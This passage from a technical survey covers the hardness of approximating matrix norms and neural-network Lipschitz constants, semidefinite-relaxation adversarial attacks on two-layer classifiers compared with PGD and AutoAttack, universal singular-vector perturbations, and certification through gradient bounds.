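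2. **Replace labels with vectors.** Each point v receives a vector a_v with n coordinates. Label i corresponds to the vector with 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. For each link and each class, the coordinates belonging to that class must have the same sum at both ends. These requirements are linear equations, and any labelling that satisfies every link also satisfies the equations. The squared lengths of the vectors must average at most 1.

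3. **Score each vector.** The score of a is the average of |a₁Z₁ + … + aₙZₙ| over independent random signs Zᵢ. A vector that represents a single label scores 1. If a has length 1 and no large coordinates, the sum is nearly Gaussian and the score is close to √(2/π), or 0.798. For 100 equal coordinates it is 0.796. This is a dictatorship test, because a "dictator" is a function that depends on only one of its inputs. Listing the sums for all 2ⁿ sign patterns at every point, and averaging their absolute values, gives the ℓ1 norm of a linear map, up to scaling.

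4. **Check the yes case.** If a labelling satisfies every link, its vectors meet all the equations and every point scores 1.

5. **Check the no case.** Suppose some vectors achieve an average score of √(2/π) + 4ε. Points without a large coordinate cannot account for this, so at least a fraction ε² of the points have one, together with a vector of length at most 1/ε. For each of these points, list the labels with large coordinates and choose one at random. The limit on length keeps the lists short.

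Suppose a link joins two such points, v and w. In the Label Cover instances used here, two given labels at a point rarely share a class, so on most links no other large coordinate can cancel v's largest coordinate within its class. That class therefore has a large sum at v and, by the equation, the same sum at w, so it contains one of w's listed labels. The random choices then satisfy the link with a probability that depends only on ε. Enough links join such points for the random labelling to satisfy a fixed fraction of all links, and choosing ζ below that fraction gives a contradiction.

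In the no case, the norm is therefore at most √(2/π) + 4ε. Taking ε small enough rules out every factor below √(π/2) for the norm and every factor below π/2 for the quadratic form.

### From π/2 to Grothendieck's constant

The Grothendieck problem's own threshold is higher, but proving this requires matrices with negative eigenvalues. Davie and Reeds had constructed such an example for their lower bound on K_G. Let f and g be functions that assign a sign to each point x of high-dimensional Gaussian space, and let P₁g be the linear part of g. The objective is the average of

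f(x) · (P₁g(x) − λg(x)).

If f and g may take unit vectors as values, setting both to x/‖x‖₂ gives an objective of about 1 − λ, because this function is almost linear. If both equal the sign of one coordinate, the objective is 2/π − λ. Subtracting λ from both values increases their ratio, just as removing the diagonal did for the triangle's Laplacian. But f and g can differ, and wherever the linear part of f is smaller than λ in absolute value, the best g is −f. This limits how much a larger λ can raise the ratio, which is about 1.677 at the best λ.

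Khot and O'Donnell turn this gap into a hardness result by replacing Gaussian points with vectors of n signs. The function that returns the i-th sign, called a dictator, is linear and takes only the values ±1, so it achieves 1 − λ without vector values. Functions far from every dictator do no better, up to a small error, than sign-valued functions on Gaussian space. This gives a dictatorship test with the same ratio. Combining the test with Unique Games rules out approximation factors below 1.677, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture.

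In 2009 Raghavendra and Steurer converted every gap instance in this way, which rules out all factors below K_G, whatever its value. According to Briët and colleagues, Raghavendra and Steurer also gave a polynomial-time algorithm whose factor comes as close to K_G as desired. Under the conjecture, only the value of K_G remains to be determined.

Bhattiprolu and colleagues proved a weaker bound assuming only P ≠ NP. They subtract λ times the identity from the matrix in the Label Cover reduction. If f and g had to be equal, the yes case would have value 1 − λ and the no case about 2/π − λ. With λ = 0.01, for example, the ratio would be 1.580, compared with 1.571 for π/2. The difficult part of the proof is showing that the best f and g nearly agree when λ is small. The theorem rules out a factor of π/2 + ε₀ for some fixed ε₀ > 0, but the paper does not give the value of ε₀. The improvement may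 be tiny, but it shows that the Grothendieck problem is strictly harder to approximate than the little one unless P = NP.

Bhattiprolu cites a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in September 2026. If the proof is correct, the K_G bound holds assuming only P ≠ NP and supersedes the bound of π/2 + ε₀.

These results also limit the radius factor for attacks. For a bilinear score at the origin, a radius factor of γ gives an approximation factor of γ². Under the conjecture, therefore, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a radius factor below √K_G, which is at least 1.33. If we assume only P ≠ NP, the limit is slightly above 1.25.

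### The general quadratic problem

When the unknowns are not split into two groups, the best known factor is of order log n. Sanjeev Arora, Eli Berger, Elad Hazan, Guy Kindler and Muli Safra proved in 2005 that, for some fixed γ₀ > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of (log n)^γ₀ unless every problem in NP has a quasipolynomial-time algorithm. The threshold could be anywhere between (log n)^γ₀ and order log n.

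An improvement would need a different relaxation or a method that uses no relaxation. Alon and colleagues had proved, without giving an example, that the standard relaxation has a gap of order log n. Khot and O'Donnell constructed an example from N random Gaussian points, using the Davie–Reeds objective with λ = 1 − ε. The relaxation's value is of order ε, while the best choice of signs achieves only order ε/log(1/ε). Since N is a fixed power of 1/ε, the ratio of the two values is of order log N.

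They also showed that the Unique Games Conjecture rules out every constant factor, even if no coefficient is positive. In that case the problem amounts to MAX CUT, except that the objective measures how far a split exceeds one half, the fraction of links a random split cuts on average. The Goemans–Williamson factor of 1.14 doesn't help with a graph whose best split cuts 55% of the links, because it guarantees only about 48%, which is less than the random average.

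These bounds do not apply when a few colours are enough for the matrix's graph, as with a score that multiplies only neighbouring pixels.

### Norms beyond the constant-factor region

For p ≥ 2 ≥ q, Ghosh reports that it is NP-hard to approximate the p→q norm within any factor below 1/(γₚ* · γ_q), with γₚ* and γ_q as defined earlier. Generalised Krivine rounding achieves a factor at most 1.145 times this bound, so any improvement for these p and q would be modest. For the gradient bound under ℓ4 perturbations, the hardness bound is 1.44 and the algorithm achieves 1.65.

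Approximation becomes much harder when both exponents of the norm are on the same side of 2. The ∞→q norm with q > 2, which bounds the gradient under ℓp perturbations for p between 1 and 2, is hard to approximate within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. This is the almost polynomial factor mentioned earlier, and it grows more slowly than every power of n. The result assumes that randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP in quasipolynomial time.

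A crude bound can still be useful at a fixed size. The Euclidean norm of a vector with m coordinates is at most m^(1/2−1/q) times its q-norm, so the relaxation for the ∞→2 norm also bounds the ∞→q norm, with an approximation factor at most m^(1/2−1/q) times larger. With 784 inputs and q = 4, the factor is 1.253 × 5.29, or about 6.6.

For quadratic scores under ℓ1 perturbations, the hardness result comes from a November 2026 preprint by Bhattiprolu on the distortion of a subspace V, which is the largest value of √n‖x‖₂/‖x‖₁ over nonzero x in V. This ratio is 1 when all coordinates have the same size and √n when only one is nonzero, so a large distortion means that V contains a vector concentrated on few coordinates. Bhattiprolu proves that, under the same assumption about randomised algorithms, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the distortion within 2^((log n)^(1−ε)). Previously,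 hardness for such a large factor was known only under the small-set expansion hypothesis, a stronger relative of the Unique Games Conjecture.

Let u be the part of x in V and w the part perpendicular to V. The quadratic score is ‖u‖₂² − β‖w‖₂², maximised over the ℓ1 ball. A large β penalises leaving V so heavily that the maximum determines the distortion.

Sparse vectors are the main difficulty in the proof. If a test reads only a few coordinates, they are usually all zero, and if it reads many, the few nonzero ones may barely affect the result. Bhattiprolu's map samples random sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to n coordinates, so that each level of sparsity has a suitable sample size. The map can be used to detect whether a vector is close to one whose coordinates all have equal magnitude, but the initial gap between yes and no cases is only slightly above 1. Taking tensor products of a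 subspace with itself multiplies distortions and amplifies the gap.

The proof works for p = 1 and for values of p that approach 1 as n grows, but not for a fixed p strictly between 1 and 2. It also does not settle the hardness of the p→2 norm for p < 2. That norm matters for bilinear scores with a positive semidefinite matrix NᵀN, because the largest change under ℓp perturbations is δ² times the square of the p→2 norm of N.

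### The formal and the true Lipschitz constant

A simple network carries the lower bounds for matrix norms over to Lipschitz constants. Let a₁, …, aₙ be the columns of any matrix A, and give the network two hidden units for each column, with incoming weights aⱼ and −aⱼ and output weight 1. Each pair adds up to |aⱼ·x|, so

f(x) = |a₁·x| + … + |aₙ·x| = ‖Aᵀx‖₁.

By the triangle inequality, the true Lipschitz constant of f for ℓ∞ perturbations is the largest value of f on the ℓ∞ unit ball, which is ‖A‖∞→1. For the formal constant, the slopes can be chosen freely, so each aⱼ can enter the gradient with coefficient −1, 0 or 1. The largest ℓ1 norm of the resulting sum is also ‖A‖∞→1.

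A better factor than K_G for the formal constant of two-layer networks would therefore give a better factor for the Grothendieck problem. Wang and colleagues prove that computing the formal constant is MAXSNP-hard, which rules out some unspecified factor above 1 unless P = NP. The network above gives explicit limits of π/2 + ε₀ if P ≠ NP and K_G under the Unique Games Conjecture. For Euclidean perturbations, both constants of the same network equal ‖A‖∞→2, so √(π/2) is the best possible factor for the formal constant.

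The two constants agree whenever a two-layer network has no negative output weights. Moving far enough in a direction t switches on every unit with wⱼ·t > 0 and switches off every unit with wⱼ·t < 0. This is the best slope pattern for that direction. For these networks, the relaxation therefore also approximates the true constant within a factor of K_G.

Negative output weights can separate the two constants by any amount. Consider the network with one input

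f(x) = relu(x) − 2relu(x − 1) + 2relu(x − 2) − … + 2relu(x − 2m).

Its slope is 0 for negative x and then alternates between 1 and −1, so the true constant is 1. Switching on only the units with positive output weights would give a slope of 2m + 1, which is the formal constant. No input produces this pattern, because any input that switches on one unit also switches on all the earlier ones. With 101 units, the formal constant is 101 times the true one, so even computing the formal constant exactly would give a poor estimate of the true constant.

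Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* rules out approximation factors of order d^(1−c), for every c > 0, for the true Lipschitz constant of general ReLU networks. The theorem covers both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations. It defines d as the number of inputs, but the accompanying text describes d as the size of the network's encoding. Under either definition, the theorem rules out every constant factor.

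This does not contradict the K_G approximation of the formal constant, because the formal constant allows any combination of slopes. For the true constant, an algorithm must also determine which combinations some input can produce, and a network can be built so that this step encodes another hard problem. The theorem uses the problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edges between them.

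UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI claims to have an algorithm that disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and that a group led by Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams is to verify the proof. The hardness of approximating the Lipschitz constant doesn't depend on the outcome, because David Zuckerman proved the same limit for sets of unlinked points assuming only P ≠ NP.

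If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of networks with two hidden layers within any finite factor. As described earlier, some two-layer networks g are positive at some input exactly when one zonotope is not contained in another. If containment holds, the network relu(g(x)) is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0; otherwise the constant is positive. An algorithm with any finite factor would distinguish these cases and so decide containment, which is impossible in polynomial time under the same assumption. This argument does not cover networks with a single hidden layer and output weights of both signs, for which a constant-factor algorithm for the true Lipschitz constant may still be possible.

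### Factors and lower bounds

The table lists the best known polynomial-time factor for each problem. "Almost polynomial" means 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) for every fixed ε > 0.

| Problem | Best factor | Ruled out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞→1 norm | K_G, between 1.773 and 1.780 | Below K_G | Unique Games Conjecture |
| ∞→1 norm | As above | π/2 + ε₀ or less | P ≠ NP |
| Positive semidefinite form over signs | π/2 | Below π/2 | P ≠ NP |
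| MAX CUT | 1.14 | Below 17/16 | P ≠ NP |
| ∞→2 norm | √(π/2) | Below √(π/2) | P ≠ NP |
| General quadratic problem on the cube | Order log n | (log n)^γ₀ | No quasipolynomial-time algorithms for NP |
| p→q norm, p ≥ 2 ≥ q | At most 1.145/(γₚ* · γ_q) | Below 1/(γₚ* · γ_q) | P ≠ NP |
| ∞→q norm, 2 < q < ∞ | A power of n | Almost polynomial | No randomised quasipolynomial-time algorithms for NP |
| Quadratic form over the ℓ1 ball | A power of n | Almost polynomial | No randomised quasipolynomial-time algorithms for NP |
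| Formal constant, one hidden layer, ℓ∞ | K_G | Below K_G | Unique Games Conjecture |
| Formal constant, one hidden layer, ℓ2 | √(π/2) | Below √(π/2) | P ≠ NP |
| True constant, two hidden layers | None | Every finite factor | P ≠ NP |

### Worst-case hardness and trained networks

All these lower bounds apply to guarantees that must hold for every matrix or network. The hard instances are constructed to encode other problems, and nothing suggests that training produces weights like theirs.

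Some of these instances are also far larger than any real network. With ε = 0.01, the reduction of Briët and colleagues rules out factors below about 1.19 for the ∞→2 norm, but the proof requires Label Cover instances where no labelling satisfies more than one link in 10⁵⁰. If some pair of the n labels satisfies a link, random labels satisfy it with probability at least 1/n², so n must be at least 10²⁵. The matrix has a row for each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns at every point, so this proof gives no lower bound for networks of practical size.

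There is some evidence that random instances can be hard too. Bhattiprolu describes a simple distribution of random subspaces in which finding a hidden sparse vector appears intractable, assuming that a related search for a hidden vector of signs is hard. This evidence covers only approximation factors slightly above 1, and the subspaces do not come from trained weights.

The loss can be measured directly for a particular network. The relaxation gives an upper bound on the formal constant, and rounding gives a lower bound. If the two differ by 5%, the relaxation is within 5% of the formal constant for that network, regardless of any hardness theorem. Measuring the gap between the formal constant and the true one instead requires an exact computation or a search over inputs. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* computes the true constant with mixed-integer programming.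 Solvers for these programs usually run much faster than their exponential worst case, but according to the paper, the method is unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers.

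## Finding an adversarial perturbation

To attack a degree-2 threshold classifier at a given input, an attacker looks for a small perturbation z that makes g(z) = zᵀAz + bᵀz + c positive. Awasthi and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a point where g is at least as large as its maximum over the δ-ball. No coordinate of this point exceeds a constant times √(log n)·δ. A variant of the algorithm attacks two-layer ReLU networks, but without the same guarantee.

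### The algorithm for degree-2 classifiers

The relaxation replaces each coordinate zᵢ by a vector uᵢ of length at most δ. An extra unit vector u₀ stands for the number 1, so the linear term bᵢzᵢ becomes bᵢ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩.

1. Find vectors that maximise Σ Aᵢⱼ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩ + Σ bᵢ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩ + c, subject to ‖uᵢ‖₂ ≤ δ for i = 1, …, n and ‖u₀‖₂ = 1.
2. Write each uᵢ as mᵢu₀ + wᵢ, where mᵢ = ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩ and wᵢ is at right angles to u₀.
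3. Draw a Gaussian vector ζ and set ẑᵢ = mᵢ + ⟨wᵢ, ζ⟩.
4. Repeat step 3 and keep the point with the largest g among those of the permitted size.

Every z in the δ-ball corresponds to the vectors uᵢ = zᵢu₀, so the relaxation's value, SDP, is at least the maximum of g over the ball. If SDP is negative, the input is robust at radius δ.

Step 2 keeps the part of uᵢ along u₀ fixed, so ẑᵢ has mean mᵢ and the linear term is preserved on average. Projecting the whole of uᵢ onto a Gaussian vector would give a number with mean zero, and the linear term would vanish on average. If every uᵢ lies along u₀, ẑ is not random and is an exact maximiser. This happens for −z² + 0.1z with δ above 0.05, where the best vector is 0.05u₀.

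### Why the rounding works

The numbers ⟨wᵢ, ζ⟩ have mean zero, and the average of ⟨wᵢ, ζ⟩⟨wⱼ, ζ⟩ is ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩. Therefore

E[ẑᵢ] = mᵢ and E[ẑᵢẑⱼ] = mᵢmⱼ + ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ = ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩.

The second equation also holds for i = j, so it covers the squared terms in g. Adding up the terms gives E[g(ẑ)] = SDP.

To bound the coordinates, note that ẑᵢ is Gaussian with mean mᵢ and standard deviation ‖wᵢ‖₂, where mᵢ² + ‖wᵢ‖₂² ≤ δ². It lies more than t standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 2e^(−t²/2). Otherwise

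|ẑᵢ| ≤ |mᵢ| + t‖wᵢ‖₂ ≤ δ√(1 + t²).

All n coordinates satisfy this bound except with probability at most 2n·e^(−t²/2), so a t of order √(log n) is enough.

It remains to show that g(ẑ) reaches its average reasonably often. A quadratic polynomial of Gaussian numbers cannot be almost always just below its average and very rarely far above it, as some random quantities are. Let Y = g(ẑ) − SDP, with standard deviation σ. The standard hypercontractive inequality gives E[Y⁴] ≤ 81σ⁴, and Hölder's inequality then gives E|Y| ≥ σ/9. Since Y has mean zero, its positive part averages at least σ/18. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most σ times the square root of the probability that Y is positive, so that probability is at least 1/324.

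Awasthi and colleagues leave the constants unspecified, but this argument gives explicit ones. With t² = 2 ln(1296n), the size bound fails with probability at most 1/648, so each draw satisfies both requirements with probability at least 1/648. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the radius factor is about 5.4, and at least one of 3,000 draws succeeds with probability at least 99%. The number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of 1/η, where η is the acceptable probability of failure.

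Random signs, which Nemirovski, Roos and Terlaky used for forms without linear terms, give better constants here too. Let V be the matrix with rows wᵢ, and rotate these vectors around u₀ until VᵀAV is diagonal. For a list ξ of random signs, the point z = m + Vξ then satisfies

g(z) = SDP + (2Am + b)ᵀVξ.

Changing the sign of ξ changes the sign of the last term, so either ξ or −ξ gives a value of at least SDP. With t² = 2 ln(4n), both points satisfy the size bound with probability at least 1/2. The radius factor is √(1 + 2 ln 4n), or about 4.1 for 784 pixels, and at least one of seven independent draws succeeds with probability at least 99%.

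The triangle from the earlier discussion of relaxations illustrates the rounding. Let g(z) = −2(z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₃) − 2.5 and δ = 1. The quadratic part has maximum 2 over the cube, so the input is robust at radius 1. Its relaxation has value 3, reached by three vectors at 120° to one another and at right angles to u₀, so SDP = 0.5 and the relaxation gives no certificate. The vectors sum to zero, so the rounded coordinates do too, and the quadratic part equals ẑ₁² + ẑ₂² + ẑ₃². This sum exceeds 2.5 in about 43% of draws. Each of those draws flips the answer, but its largest coordinate in absolute value is above 1.118, the smallest radius at which a flip exists.

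On real images, the factor can make the guarantee useless. At δ = 0.3, a common radius for MNIST, a factor of 4.1 allows changes of 1.24, which is more than the full pixel range of 0 to 1. At δ = 0.01, the same factor allows changes of 0.041. The earlier hardness results make a much better factor unlikely for arbitrary quadratic scores.

The factor disappears under Euclidean perturbations because polynomial-time methods can find the exact maximum of a quadratic over a Euclidean ball. *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) uses a semidefinite program in this setting for networks with polynomial activations.

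### The variant for two-layer ReLU networks

For a two-layer ReLU network, the attacker maximises

yᵀAz + (Ax*)ᵀy + c₁ᵀz − Σⱼ |βⱼ + Bⱼ·z| + c₀

over z in the ball and signs y, where A comes from the helpful hidden units and B from the opposing ones.

The program again has a vector uᵢ = mᵢu₀ + wᵢ of length at most δ for each input coordinate, and a vector pⱼ of length at most 1 for each sign yⱼ. Each product yⱼzᵢ becomes ⟨pⱼ, uᵢ⟩, and the linear terms use u₀ as before. In the subtracted part, m replaces z, giving −Σⱼ |βⱼ + Bⱼ·m|. This expression is concave, so linear constraints can represent it and the program remains solvable.

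The rounding scales the two sets of variables differently. With a small number ε,

ẑᵢ = mᵢ + (1/ε)⟨wᵢ, ζ⟩ and ŷⱼ = ⟨pⱼ, u₀⟩ + ε⟨pⱼ′, ζ⟩,

where pⱼ′ is the part of pⱼ at right angles to u₀. The factors cancel in every product, so the average of ŷⱼẑᵢ is still ⟨pⱼ, uᵢ⟩. The numbers yⱼ are not part of the perturbation. They only express the norm ‖A(x* + z)‖₁ as a maximum, and values outside the range from −1 to 1 would overstate it. A small ε keeps them close to this range and moves the excess into ẑ, where an attacker can accept a larger radius. Awasthi and colleagues take ε of order 1/√(log k), where k is the number of helpful units.

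This variant has no unconditional guarantee, because the program ignores how the random part of ẑ affects the opposing units. That part can raise the average of |βⱼ + Bⱼ·ẑ| but never lower it, and the factor 1/ε makes any increase larger. Awasthi and colleagues can prove a guarantee under regularity conditions, but they consider this unsatisfactory because the conditions are on the program's solution rather than the network. The zonotope networks described earlier rule out a guarantee that covers every two-layer network, with any radius factor, unless P = NP.

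The program can fail to certify a network even when no adversarial perturbation exists. Consider the one-input network f(x) = 2|x| − |x| + 0.1, with two hidden units for each absolute value. Its score is |x| + 0.1, so the answer never changes. At x* = 0, the program allows a vector u of length δ at right angles to u₀. This makes the opposing term zero and the helpful term δ, so the relaxation has value δ − 0.1. For δ above 0.1, the program gives no certificate, and no draw can find an adversarial perturbation because there is none.

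Other relaxations of ReLU networks are sometimes exact, and then they return the best perturbation without rounding. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) shows exactly when this happens for a single unit. The attacker wants to change the unit's input as little as possible while bringing its output within ρ of a positive target. The relaxation is always exact if the input starts at zero or above. If the input starts at −1 and the target is 1, the relaxation is exact only when ρ is less than ½ or at least 1.

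### The MNIST experiment

Awasthi and colleagues tested the variant on two-layer networks with 784 inputs, 1,024 hidden units and 10 outputs. They compared it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack from Aleksander Madry and colleagues. PGD repeatedly moves the input a short distance in the direction that most increases the network's loss and returns it to the ball whenever it leaves. Before the test at δ = 0.3, Awasthi and colleagues trained the network to resist PGD.

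Solving one semidefinite program took about 200 seconds on a desktop computer. Attacking all 10,000 MNIST test images against all nine other classes would take about 208 days, so Awasthi and colleagues attacked only subsets of the images and tried only the class with the second-highest score for each image. A full search would find at least as many adversarial perturbations.

Rounding produces coordinates larger than δ, so they also had to solve the program at a smaller radius αδ, with α chosen so that the rounded perturbations would stay within δ. The largest of 784 standard Gaussian numbers is typically about 3.3 in absolute value, and the factor 1/ε enlarges the perturbation further, so α may need to be well below 0.3. They used α = 0.07 for δ = 0.3 (a program radius of 0.021) and α = 0.2 for δ = 0.01 (a program radius of 0.002). A negative value from one of these programs would certify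 only the smaller radius.

| δ | α | Successes where PGD had succeeded | Successes where PGD had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 297 of 300 | 244 of 800 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 138 of 138 | 45 of 100 |

At δ = 0.3 the images were random samples from each group, so the attack would probably succeed on about 30% of all the images where PGD had failed. The 45% success rate at δ = 0.01 does not extend to the remaining images, because Awasthi and colleagues chose the 100 images with the smallest difference between the two highest outputs, which should be the easiest to attack. These 45 images still raise the number known to be vulnerable at that radius from 138 to 183, an increase of about a third.

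The perturbations themselves also looked different. The semidefinite attack often changed a few specific areas of the image, unlike PGD.

### How strong was the comparison?

Awasthi and colleagues do not state how many steps PGD took or how often it restarted from a new random point, and both affect its success rate. Their program also limits the size of each change without requiring the new pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, and they do not mention clipping the results. Without clipping, their attack could use changes unavailable to an attack restricted to valid images.

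Later work found that PGD often misses adversarial perturbations. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies the fixed step size and the usual loss, cross-entropy, as two causes. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. When a network is very confident, the gradient of this loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to move in. The semidefinite attack avoids this problem because it maximises a difference between scores. PGD applied to that difference would be a fairer baseline.

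Croce and Hein's suite, AutoAttack, combines two improved versions of PGD with two other attacks. They applied it to 49 defended models that don't use randomness. In all but one case, they found a lower accuracy under attack than originally reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

Nine of these models were for MNIST at δ = 0.3. Square Attack, which makes random changes to the image and uses no gradients, was the strongest single attack on every one, or tied for strongest. For the model trained by Madry and colleagues, the reported accuracy under attack was 89.62%. Accuracy was 90.57% under Croce and Hein's improved PGD, 88.56% under Square Attack, and 88.50% under the whole suite. A method without gradients would therefore plausibly find perturbations that PGD misses on MNIST. However, Square Attack needs only 5,000 evaluations of the network, far less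 computation than a 200-second program.

The size of the improvement also suggests a weak baseline. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy by 1 to 7 percentage points on eight of the nine MNIST models and broke the ninth completely. The semidefinite attack succeeded on 30% of the images on which PGD had failed. The networks differ, so this is only indirect evidence. Running AutoAttack on the same two-layer network would show how many of the 244 new perturbations require a semidefinite program.

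Gradient attacks can leave the robustness of networks of this shape largely undetermined. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) evaluated a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, trained on adversarial examples, at δ = 0.1 on MNIST. The best combination of attacks and certificates showed only that its robust error was between 10% and 99%. For a similar network that classified traffic signs, the exact smallest Euclidean perturbation was known for almost every test image. On 18.5% of the test images, the widely used Carlini–Wagner attack returned a perturbation at least 10% longer than necessary.

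Another alternative to gradient descent relies on a ReLU network being linear on each of many regions of the input space. Within one region, finding the shortest adversarial perturbation is a convex problem. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) solve this problem in 400 or 500 regions, choosing each new region near the best perturbation so far. Their method handles networks with more than 2.5 million units, and they used it to show that PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack sometimes greatly overestimated robustness to Euclidean perturbations. The method has no global guarantee either, because a network has too many regions to check them all.

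### One perturbation for many inputs

Semidefinite programs are too slow for large image classifiers, but a much simpler iterative method can search for large values of a matrix norm. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) uses this method to find a universal perturbation, a single z that changes the classifier's answer on many images.

Let h(x) be the outputs of one hidden layer. For small z, the change h(x + z) − h(x) is approximately J(x)z, where the Jacobian J(x) is the matrix containing the slope of each output with respect to each input coordinate. Khrulkov and Oseledets stack the Jacobians for a batch of images into one tall matrix J and maximise ‖Jz‖_q subject to ‖z‖ₚ = δ. The maximum is δ times the p→q norm of J, and a z that attains it is called a (p, q)-singular vector. They expect a large disturbance in the hidden layer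 to carry through to the output and change the network's answer.

The iteration is a generalisation of the power method for singular values, which David Boyd introduced in 1974. Let ψᵣ(t) = sign(t)·|t|^(r−1), applied to each coordinate separately. Starting from a random z, repeat

z ← ψₚ*(Jᵀψ_q(Jz)), rescaled so that ‖z‖ₚ = δ.

For p = ∞, p* is 1 and ψ₁ is the sign function, so every coordinate of z becomes ±δ. If q is also 1, each round has two steps:

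y ← sign(Jz) and z ← δ·sign(Jᵀy).

This is alternating maximisation for the Grothendieck problem. The first step chooses the best y for the current z, and the second chooses the best z for that y. With a single image and the network's loss in place of the hidden layer, J has only one row, and the iteration reduces to the fast gradient sign method. (Khrulkov and Oseledets describe this as the case p = 1, but the sign of the gradient is the solution for p = ∞.)

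The value never decreases in the alternating version, but the iteration can stop far below the maximum. Let J have rows (K + 1, −K) and (−K, K + 1) for a large number K, and let δ = 1. Starting from z = (1, 1), the iteration gives y = (1, 1) and then z = (1, 1), so it stops with value 2. The maximum is 4K + 2, attained at y = z = (1, −1), so the ratio between the maximum and the iteration's result can be arbitrarily large from an unlucky start. Krivine's rounding guarantees an approximation factor of 1.782 for the same problem.

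The iteration's advantage is that it never forms the matrix J, which can be very large. For 64 images and the first pooling layer of the image classifier VGG-19, J has about 7.7 trillion entries and would occupy roughly 30 terabytes. The iteration uses only the products Jz and Jᵀy, which software for training neural networks can compute directly. The product J(x)ᵀy is the gradient of ⟨y, h(x)⟩ with respect to x. Differentiating ⟨J(x)ᵀy, z⟩ with respect to y then gives J(x)z.

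Khrulkov and Oseledets computed perturbations from 64 ImageNet photographs, with p = ∞ and q = 10. They changed each pixel value by at most 10 on the scale from 0 to 255 and tested the perturbations on 50,000 photographs. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. With the best layer they tried for each network, it was 60% for VGG-19, 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet50. With 32 images, their method reached a fooling rate near 60% on VGG-19 in about a minute. The earlier method of Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took about 10 minutes with 128 images and reached roughly 20%.

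These perturbations also work on other networks. The one computed from VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet50 on 47%, more than the perturbations computed from those networks did. Maximising the disturbance of a hidden layer evidently does not maximise the fooling rate. In VGG-16, one layer had a singular value more than five times that of another, but its perturbation had a slightly lower fooling rate.

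Even an exact singular vector would not guarantee a successful attack. The linear approximation may be inaccurate at the chosen perturbation size, and a large change in a hidden layer may not change the model's answer. The iteration also gives no upper bound on the norm, so it cannot provide a certificate.

The choice of q affects both the fooling rate and the difficulty of approximating the norm. Khrulkov and Oseledets obtained their best fooling rate on VGG-19 with q near 5. In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024), Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets found that lower values worked better for most networks, and q = 1 gave the best sparse attack on all nine networks in their main comparison.

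The attack by Kuvshinova and colleagues changes only 5% of the pixels. At each step, it computes Jᵀψ_q(Jz), keeps the entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. The number of entries it keeps starts high and falls gradually to the target, because truncated power iteration is known to converge only from a narrow range of starting points. Using 256 images to compute each perturbation, they reached fooling rates of about 94% to 95% on three ResNet models, 52.5% on a vision transformer and 15% on EfficientNetB3. The earlier dense attack reached 36% to 50% on the same ResNet models. But the sparse attack could change a pixel by up to its full range, while the dense one was limited to 10/255 of that range, so these results do not show which attack is more effective when both have the same limit per pixel.

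## Certifying a whole network through a bound on its gradient

A single number L̂ can certify a two-layer network at every input. If the score never changes by more than L̂ times the size of the perturbation, an input x with score f(x) is robust at every radius below |f(x)|/L̂. Raghunathan and colleagues compute L̂ with a semidefinite program that uses only the network's weights, and they add L̂ to the training objective to keep it small.

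### One program for every input

The gradient bound limits the change in the score to δL, where L is the formal Lipschitz constant. As derived earlier, L is half the ∞→1 norm of E = [M, M**1**], where M = Wᵀdiag(v). Raghunathan and colleagues replace that norm with its semidefinite relaxation:

L̂ = ½ max Σᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ ⟨tᵢ, rⱼ⟩ over unit vectors tᵢ and rⱼ.

The program has one vector tᵢ for each input coordinate, one rⱼ for each hidden unit, and one more for the extra column of E. For MNIST images and 500 hidden units, that makes 1,285 vectors.

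Once L̂ is computed, certifying an input takes one evaluation of the network and one division. Ten classes require 45 programs, one for each pair, with v set to the difference between the two classes' output weights. The certified radius at x is then the smallest ratio, over the nine other classes, of the predicted class's lead in score to that pair's L̂. The method also works for other activation functions whose slopes lie between 0 and 1. The slope of a sigmoid never exceeds ¼, so its bound is a quarter as large.

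### A network with two hidden units

Consider the network

f(x) = relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂).

The network's gradient is (1, 1) or (1, −1) when one unit is on, (2, 0) when both are on, and zero when both are off. Its ℓ1 norm is 2 whenever at least one unit is on, so the true and formal Lipschitz constants are both 2.

The matrix E has rows (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0). For given vectors r₁, r₂ and r₃, the best t₁ and t₂ point in the directions of the sums they multiply. The relaxation therefore maximises

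½(‖r₁ + r₂ + 2r₃‖₂ + ‖r₁ − r₂‖₂).

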